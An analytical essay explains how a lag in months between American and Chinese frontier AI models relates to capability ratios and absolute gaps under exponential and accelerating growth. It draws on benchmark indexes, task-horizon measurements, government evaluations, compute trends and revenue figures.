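# Constant lags in months and widening gaps in capability under exponential AI progress

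## Three ways to state a lead, and what growth does to each

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The "frontier" means the most capable models at a given date, in one country or in the world. The American frontier has so far stayed ahead of the Chinese one, and people usually state that lead in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and always by between four and 14.

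Observers disagree about what such a figure means. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that China was closing the gap, and quoted a scholar who called it "narrow and fragile". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) fitted trend lines to both countries' models and found a lag of about six months, with no catch-up ahead. Someone else could compare how much work the same models can do and conclude that China is falling further behind. These observers need not disagree about any fact. When both countries' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, China can remain six months behind while the difference in capability widens.

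### Lag, ratio and absolute difference

Development economists faced this problem long before anyone compared AI models. In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, Sicherl (1987) complained that statistics on inequality nearly always compare two groups at a single date and leave time out. On a graph with years along the bottom and two rising curves, the leader's above the follower's, the vertical distance between the curves is the absolute difference, or the leader's level minus the follower's, in the units of the scale. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's at the same date. The horizontal distance between the curves is the lag, or how long ago the leader had the level the follower has now.

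In one of Sicherl's examples, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had already reached the women's 1976 wage in 1969. The ratio of 1.37 and the lag of seven years describe the same gap, and Sicherl thought neither figure was adequate on its own.

The lag is backward-looking because it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level, not on anything the leader has done since. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need, from now, to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ considerably. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a backward-looking lag of six months and a forward-looking lag of 11 months, the expected time from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until Chinese developers match it. Unless the text says otherwise, "lag" here means the backward-looking kind.

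Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. A follower six months behind would need six months if it advanced entirely by its own efforts. But followers also learn from leaders, through publications, copying, hiring, the outputs of the leader's models, or theft. These gains, which economists call diffusion, are largest when the leader is far ahead and shrink as the follower gets close, because there is less left to learn. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a follower that starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress from diffusion. Once the leader halts, that follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not offered as estimates of China's position, but for any follower that depends on diffusion in this way, a lag of six months understates how long a halted leader would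 stay in front.

The measures also require different kinds of scale. A lag requires only that higher scores mean more capable models. Stretching the scale or taking its logarithm doesn't change the date on which the leader passed a given level. A ratio also requires a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured, and most AI benchmarks lack one. The Next Web (2026) gave the gap between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7%, which is a percentage of a benchmark score. Adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink that percentage, though no model would have changed. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits statistically to many benchmarks, has no true zero either, so its gaps are given in points. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which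 anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points.

Two quantities do have a true zero, and most of the comparisons that follow use them. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs; a lab with twice as many chips of the same kind has twice the compute. Task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours refer to how long a skilled person would take, and that an AI agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. The tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear criteria for success, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything that an experienced professional does in a day. The work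 it can do is closer to what a new hire or freelancer with no background on the project could finish in that time.

These distinctions matter because a recurring idea in the debate on AI and national power is that one side's lead might become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines this advantage as the ability to achieve "complete world domination", whether or not anyone uses that ability. Nobody knows how large a lead would suffice, or even whether the size that matters is a number of months, a multiple or an amount.

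### A follower on the leader's path

The simplest follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months late. If the leader's capability at time t is x(t), the follower's is x(t − L). The absolute difference, x(t) − x(t − L), is what the leader has gained in the last L months. The ratio, x(t) / x(t − L), is the factor by which the leader's capability has multiplied over the same period.

With a constant lag of L months, the difference widens if the leader now gains more in L months than it used to. The ratio widens only if the leader now grows by a larger factor in L months than it used to, which is a much stronger condition. Whether either condition holds depends on how the leader grows. The examples below keep L at six months and use illustrative numbers, not measurements of any country's models.

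Suppose first that growth is linear and the leader adds two hours to its task horizon every month, with the follower six months behind. When the leader is at 16 hours, the follower is at four. A year later they are at 40 and 28. The difference stays at 12 hours, but the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.4 and keeps falling towards 1. A six-month lag therefore matters less each year, at least in relative terms.

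Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses a cycling example to show what happens to a lead when the leader speeds up. Two riders pass every point on the road thirty seconds apart. On the flat, at 36 kilometres an hour, they are 300 metres apart. Further on, when both are going downhill at 72, they are 600 metres apart, although neither has pedalled harder than the other. The example covers only the absolute difference between them. What happens to the ratio depends on the kind of acceleration.

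Exponential growth is the case people usually have in mind for AI. Capability doubles every d months (the doubling time), so x(t) = x(0) × 2^(t/d). The leader goes through L/d doublings in L months, so the ratio is constant at 2^(L/d). The absolute difference is x(t) × (1 − 2^(−L/d)), a fixed share of the leader's level, so it also doubles every d months.

For software tasks *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a doubling time of about four months. With d = 4 and L = 6, the leader doubles one and a half times during the lag, and the ratio is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Starting the leader at 16 hours gives this:

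| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 5.7 hours | 2.83 | 10.3 hours |
| 6 | 45 hours | 16 hours | 2.83 | 29 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 45 hours | 2.83 | 83 hours |

A constant lag means that the follower's column is the leader's column moved down one row. Measured in eight-hour working days, the leader starts with tasks of two days and the follower with tasks of two thirds of a day. After a year, the leader's tasks are 16 days long and the follower's are not quite six. The lead is unchanged in months and as a multiple, but the gap in hours has grown eightfold.

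The hours are the least certain part of the measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times put back in. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error of plausible size in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affects both countries' models alike, the ratio and the lag stay the same, but the opening difference of 10.3 hours could be anything from 4.5 to 24. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026, so most of the table could not be checked with those tasks.

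Ratios also have a weakness, because the same ratio can represent different gaps in capability at different time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a factor of ten. Outside that flat range, difficulty rises by roughly the same amount each time task length doubles, so a ratio of 2.83 should represent about the same gap at 16 hours as at five. The same ratio represented a smaller gap at the short horizons of early models.

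Whether a gap widens also depends on the scale, because taking logarithms turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. If an index rises by the same number of points each year while the task horizon doubles on schedule, a follower with a constant lag will stay the same number of points behind on the index but fall more and more hours behind on the tasks. Neither unit is right in general. The absolute difference may matter if what is at stake is measured in those units, such as hours of work, dollars or chips. Otherwise, a growing difference may be just a by-product of the scale.

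### Growth that speeds up

Growth is accelerating, or superexponential as many writers call it, when its doubling time gets shorter. This could happen if better AI made AI research faster, which would give better AI sooner, and so on. The simplest formula with this property is capability = 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed future date. Capability doubles each time half of the time remaining before T passes, so the next doubling takes six months when 12 months remain but only two weeks when one month remains. The formula gives infinity at T, and no real quantity can become infinite, so it can only describe a stretch of growth before something stops it.

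A follower six months behind on this path has capability 1/(T − t + 6), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 6/(T − t). The next table multiplies both capabilities by 192, which doesn't change the ratios, so that the leader again starts at 16 hours and the case is comparable with the one above.

| Months left until T | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
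| 12 | 16 hours | 10.7 hours | 1.5 | 5.3 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 2 | 16 hours |
| 1 | 192 hours | 27 hours | 7 | 165 hours |

The lag is six months in every row, but the leader goes from 1.5 times the follower's capability to seven times. Early on, six months is a small part of the time that remains, so the leader makes little progress in it, while near the end it covers several doublings. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the same point about national economies. If countries follow superexponential paths, an initial lead keeps growing.

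A constant lag can produce a widening gap even when the formula for capability does not run to infinity. In Gan's model, capability rises from 0, where AI systems automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed the climb takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. If we solve Gan's equation for the leader and add a follower that repeats the same path six months later, the follower is about 0.06 behind at the start, 0.2 behind at month 12 and 0.7 behind at month 18, when the leader reaches 1. (Gan's own follower gains from diffusion and does not simply repeat the path.) The index has no true zero, so it cannot give the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, but the gaps show how much of the climb can happen in the last six months.

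If the lag is constant, exponential growth widens the absolute difference in capability but not the ratio, however fast the growth is. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shortens. Much discussion of AI races gets this wrong because people take "exponential" to mean "explosive" and assume that a steady doubling time multiplies leads. Suppose a leader stays six months ahead of its rival and capability doubles every four months. If a decisive strategic advantage requires ten times the rival's capability, the leader will never have one. If it requires a fixed absolute difference in capability, the leader will eventually have one, provided growth continues for long enough.

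The acceleration also has to continue. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, compared with about four months in mid-2026. With a six-month lag, a change from seven months to four would raise the ratio from 1.81 to 2.83. It would then stay at 2.83 unless the doubling time fell again. The evidence on the shape of the real curve has been changing. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the type of curve that includes 1/(T − t). Epoch AI has since tried eight kinds of curve, starting with a straight line, on several capability measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant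 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that measurement is not getting any easier.

### Followers that are slower or faster

For exponential growth, Sicherl gives a formula that also covers real followers, which do not copy the leader's path exactly. The lag equals the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the leader's growth rate. Dividing by the follower's growth rate instead gives the forward-looking lag. Equivalently, the lag is the number of doublings between the two sides multiplied by the leader's doubling time in months.

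The lag can therefore shrink even when the follower isn't catching up. A ratio of 2.83 is one and a half doublings, which is a lag of ten and a half months if the leader doubles every seven months, and six months if it doubles every four. If both countries speed up together, the lag falls from the first figure to the second while the ratio stays at 2.83. The same is true of Sicherl's wage gap. At 1% growth a year, that 37% would have been a lag of 31 years instead of seven. A falling lag in months may only mean that the whole field got faster.

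Suppose now that the follower is slower, doubling every five months while the leader doubles every four, and that it starts six months behind. After a year the leader is at 128 hours and the follower at 30. The ratio has grown from 2.83 to 4.3 and the lag from six months to 8.4. The lag will keep growing by 2.4 months a year as long as both rates hold. The forward-looking lag was longer from the start, at 7.5 months, because it measures how long the follower takes, at its slower rate, to reach the leader's current level.

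A follower that stays six months behind the leader year after year has kept pace. Under exponential growth, it grows at the leader's rate, whether through its own research or through diffusion. Under accelerating growth, it grows more slowly than the leader at any given date, because it is still on an earlier, flatter part of the path, but it passes each level of capability as fast as the leader did six months earlier. In either case, if the follower were losing its ability to keep up, its lag in months would grow.

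A faster follower does catch up, and Sicherl gives the time this takes as the logarithm of the ratio divided by the difference between the two growth rates. If the follower doubles every three months and the leader every four, they draw level after 18 months, at a task horizon of about 360 hours. After 12 months, the lag has fallen from six months to two and the ratio from 2.83 to 1.41. But the leader is then at 128 hours and the follower at about 90, so the absolute difference has grown from ten hours to 37. It keeps growing for roughly another month. For most of the time the follower is catching up, it would therefore be correct to report both that it is closing in and that the gap in hours is wider than ever.

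## What benchmarks show about the lag and the distance

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are the main evidence on whether China is keeping pace, catching up or slipping back. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because nearly every model scores close to zero while it is new and hard, and close to 100% once models have mastered it. To follow the lag from 2023 to 2026, researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the index with the most published work on the lag.

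### How the index works

The ECI rests on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same table of results. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two. Difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and slope is how steeply scores rise around that point. A model of capability C should then score

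1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once, looking for the values that come closest to the scores models actually got. Anthropic has its own version of the index, in which GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus is a little weaker than that, so it should score just under 50%. It scored 50.4%.

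Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch can add harder ones as the old ones become too easy. The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so it doesn't determine the scale's starting point or the size of a unit. Epoch set both by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them.

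In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

### Reading months off the index

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far on each day from 2023 to December 2025, finds the last time the leading American model was no better, and counts the months since. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had still not passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

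Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models lagged by three months, or 7 points. By May 2026, its estimates were four months and 8 points.

These averages of seven, three and four months don't form a series, so they don't show that China halved its lag and then fell slightly further behind. The October figure covers open models from every country since 2023, and in the summer of 2024 the best of them was American. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until September of that year, so for a few weeks the gap was zero. Epoch also used a more generous test of catching up in the two comparisons of open and closed models than in the one between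 countries.

At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap in the May figures should correspond to a lag of nearly seven months, yet the reported lag is four. Part of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided that an open model had caught up. It resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. An open model can pass this test while probably still being the weaker of the two, which shortens the lag. If Epoch had simply required a higher score, the lag would have been six months. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps and the 14 points a year is an average.

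The 8-point difference is the safer of the two numbers because it comes from subtracting one score from another and does not depend on the 5% rule. Another problem with the rule is that noisier scores make it easier for a follower to count as having caught up.

### One model, several lags

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, ranked K3 first for front-end coding. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking.

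*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Each result is a range because no American frontier model had exactly K3's score. The lower figure is the age of the American model scoring just above K3, and the higher figure is the age of the one just below. Trend lines through both countries' releases gave lags of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 on the second. If the trends continue, China will overtake America on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but will never do so on the ECI.

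The ECI score used here, 155.5, was a preliminary estimate from benchmark results that Epoch and Moonshot had published, because Epoch had not yet scored K3. Epoch has since scored K3 higher, at 157.3, but its score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model, has also risen, from 160 to 162.5. K3 is still between the same two American models, so its lag hasn't changed.

The indexes differ partly because they contain different tests. Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights by hand, and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Customers pay for these skills, and every lab can see and train for them. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis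 index. The ECI is the better guide to whether China has reached the American frontier in general, because it accounts for how hard each test is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI also uses item response theory, but it fits a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark and leaves out the slope. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December.

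For these three Chinese models there are several estimates made in different ways. The table gives the lag at release, in months.

| Model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index | US government tests | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2 | 2.2 | 8 | 8.5–10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 0.6–2 | 3.4 | 6 | 6.9–8.3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | about 1 | 1.2–1.6 | cybersecurity only | 4.4–5.3 |

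The first column gives the age of the American models that each developer's results roughly matched. The Artificial Analysis figures for the first two models come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The figures in the last column come from applying the K3 analysis's method to Epoch's scores. For every model, the developer's own tests give the shortest lag and the ECI gives the longest. The two item-response methods roughly agree, although different organisations ran them with different sets of tests.

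*How far behind are open models?* split 17 benchmarks into public ones and private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, most likely because developers train towards the tests they expect to report. CAISI found the same pattern with PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, compared with 74% and 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering.

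The lag also depends on the field. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a six-month-old model overall, but with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. K3 looks weaker in cybersecurity than its general scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is far behind on average can sometimes do what the leaders do.

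### How long until China matches Mythos

These lags are all backward-looking. For the forward-looking lag, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated an ECI score of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. The trend line for China as a whole reaches 161 in March 2027, which gives the 11-month lag (90% range 8.7 to 14.4). Individual companies have steeper trends. Moonshot's reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement.

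These figures count from the American model's release. Counting from K3's release in mid-July, China would need about eight more months on the national trend and a little over five on Moonshot's. Both starting points are legitimate, but only the second gives the time China still needs.

The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one here mainly because Mythos Preview was a large jump, which does not affect K3's backward-looking lag. The forecast is also weak because it extends lines through only a handful of releases. Including Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, raises Anthropic's trend from 18 to 25 points a year.

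### The same gap in points, odds and hours

The ECI frontier has risen linearly over the same two years in which task horizons have grown exponentially. Both trends can describe the same progress. In the ECI formula, adding a fixed number of points to a model's capability multiplies its odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in points means exponential growth in odds.

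On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4, released within a day of it, scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, a gap of nine percentage points. The gap in capability is the same in both cases, but it looks much smaller on the easier task.

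We can convert points to hours using the doubling time of task horizons, which is now about four months. At 14 points a year, one doubling corresponds to 4.7 points. Epoch's gap of 8 points between open and closed models is then 1.7 doublings, or a ratio of about 3.3 in task length. If the gap stays at 8 points, that ratio stays the same, but the difference in hours grows as task horizons lengthen.

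The conversion between ECI points and task-horizon doublings isn't fixed, however. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate rose by about 90% in April 2024, from 8 points a year to 15, while the growth rate of METR's task horizons rose by only 40%, in October of that year. When task horizons doubled every seven months, 8 points at the current ECI pace would have equaled only about one doubling. A steady gap in points can therefore correspond to a growing ratio in task length if horizons speed up and the index does not.

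In METR's measurements, which Epoch reproduces, the gap between leading and trailing models can grow in minutes while shrinking as a ratio. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a task horizon of five minutes, and OpenAI's o1-preview, released a week earlier, had one of 22 minutes. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of 54 minutes, and Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released that July, had one of 110 minutes. Between the first pair and the second, the difference rose from 17 minutes to 56, while the ratio fell from 4.4 to 2.0.

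| | September 2024 pair | November 2025 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in task horizon | 17 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Ratio of task horizons | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Difference on the ECI | 6.7 points | 0.8 points |

Between the first pair and the second, the gap more than tripled in minutes, halved as a ratio and fell almost to zero in points. The table can't be used to measure the national lead, because Grok 4 was no longer the leading American model by November 2025 and the uncertainty is large (the 54 minutes could be anything from 25 to 98). But it does show that, for the same models, whether the gap is widening depends on the unit.

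The choice of scale matters less for a lag, and the two measures agree better on Kimi K2 Thinking when the comparison is in months. Its 54-minute task horizon falls between those of o1 (39 minutes, December 2024) and o3 (91 minutes, April 2025), which puts it seven to 11 months behind. On the ECI, it was about seven months behind.

The 2.7% American lead in Stanford's AI Index is hard to interpret because the rating scale has no true zero. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the underlying Arena ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower rating. By the usual formula for such ratings, it means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Both models probably give good answers to many of the questions people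 ask on Arena.

Stanford's comparison with the past is also hard to interpret. It compares the 2.7% gap, which is a percentage of a rating, with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, measured on benchmarks where zero means no correct answers. The gap has certainly shrunk since 2023, when the first Chinese models on the ECI were far behind, but these figures don't show by how much. By contrast, the same report shows the best closed model's lead over the best open one growing from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

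### Unreleased models and worn-out tests

Every estimate so far compares released models, and labs often have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Epoch has no official score for it. If American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do, the real lag is longer than the measured one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and nobody outside the labs knows how much the two delays differ.

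Government testers at CAISI get somewhat closer to the limits of the American models because they switch off the filters that companies put around their public versions. That is the right choice for comparing what two countries could do, but a member of the public using the same American models would get less help with hacking than the scores suggest.

Tests that have become too easy also make followers look closer to the leader. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the software-attack benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. In an average of raw scores, the three nearly perfect mathematics results would offset much of that gap. Item response theory reduces the problem because it takes into account that even a large difference in capability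 should produce only a small difference in scores near the top of a scale. But it can't recover information that an easy test never collected, so the estimate depends heavily on the few hard tests left.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and between releases the follower falls one day further behind every day. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was 8.3 months behind the American trend line. Kimi K3 came out the next day and the lag fell to 5.1 months, although no lab had made three months of progress overnight.

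### Has the lag been constant?

The table below compares Chinese models from Epoch AI's list with Epoch's straight-line trend for the American frontier. Each was the best Chinese model on the ECI when it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months behind American trend | Points behind best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4.1 | 3 |
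| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 | 5 |

By these figures, the lag more than tripled between January 2025 and April 2026, then fell by a third. The rise is too large to be noise, since moving each model's score to the ends of its 90% interval still puts R1's lag between 1.3 and 4.3 months and K2.6's between 6.3 and 9 months. The fall since April is less certain, because K3's lag could be anywhere from 3.1 to 7.3 months. Epoch's list stops in mid-August 2026, and labs in both countries have released newer models since.

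R1 is also an unusually favourable starting point for China. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that DeepSeek had released 25 days earlier, scored 6.6 points lower. The Chinese frontier rose by 15.6 points a year from V3 to Kimi K3, but by only 11.9 from R1 to Kimi K3. America's rose by 14, so the choice of starting model determines whether China appears to be catching up or falling behind. Anyone who presents a trend in the gap over a year or two should therefore show how it changes without the first point.

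Other records also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag of open models peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to 2–3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when R1 appeared. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute's estimate for open models fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months more recently.

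The lag has not been strictly constant. It has moved by several months in both directions, and its trend differs between tests. But on the broad measures it has mostly stayed between four and eight months since the middle of 2025, while the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. There is no good evidence that China has caught up in general capability, or that the American lead is growing when measured in months. "About half a year" is a fair summary for any argument that doesn't depend on the difference between five months and seven.

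Even changes within that band matter for other measures. With task horizons doubling every four months, the leader's tasks are 2.4 times as long as the follower's at a lag of five months and four times as long at a lag of eight months.

Whether the band holds will depend partly on chips. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. American rules announced in January 2026 could have let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers were likely to make that year. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the analysis behind the 890,000 figure, expected the rules to boost China's AI capabilities significantly.

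Losing access to chips would presumably do the opposite, and it could lengthen the lag even if each new Chinese model were as good as before relative to the American trend. In the first half of 2026, a new best Chinese model arrived about every five weeks. If shortages stretched that interval to six months, the average lag would grow by more than two months because China would wait longer between releases.

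## What a few months are worth in compute and economic value

The value of a six-month lag depends on what the leader has gained in that time, and the leader's compute, prices and sales have changed at very different rates.

### Six months in other units

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer runs to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, every six months.

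Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Price of Progress* what it cost to run models through whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, or a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in six months.

Anthropic's revenue is a convenient example because the company has filed accounts in order to sell shares. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) gives revenue of $17.0 billion for the three months to September 2026 and $11.6 billion for the three months before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the $11.6 billion was up 144% on the previous quarter, which implies about $4.7 billion for January to March. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 3.6 in six months.

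The table applies these rates to a follower exactly six months behind.

| | Ratio now | Ratio in a year | Difference now | Difference in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ calculations | 14 × 10²⁶ calculations |
| Price of a task that costs $1 from the leader today | 2.2–3.2 | 2.2–3.2 | $1.24–2.16 | $0.22–0.25 |
| Quarterly revenue | 3.6 | 1.6–2.2 | $12 billion | $15–42 billion |

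The compute row starts from 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the largest runs today are probably bigger. A larger starting figure would raise both differences but not change the ratio.

In the price row, the gap narrows because the price falls while the lag stays constant. The follower's customers always pay two or three times as much for the same task, but over a year the extra cost falls from one or two dollars to about 25 cents.

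The revenue row is the least certain. Its higher figures for next year assume that Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the latest quarter. The lower figures use the growth of its run rate, a more recent but rougher measure. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month of subscriptions. The run rate rose 25% in three months, from the end-of-July figure in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* to $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic warns that growth will slow further, possibly sharply. On either assumption, the ratio falls while the difference in dollars grows.

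The value of a lag can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, so a company following five months behind would have had about a fifth of Anthropic's run rate in May. By the end of October, the same company, still five months behind, would have had more than half.

Real followers' lags also differ from one quantity to another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was about seven months behind the American trend on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Kimi K2.5 was at least 34 months behind in compute. It used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, which was less than six months older, and scored two points lower. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Developers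 had found more efficient methods in the meantime, and Moonshot could learn from models that others had already built.

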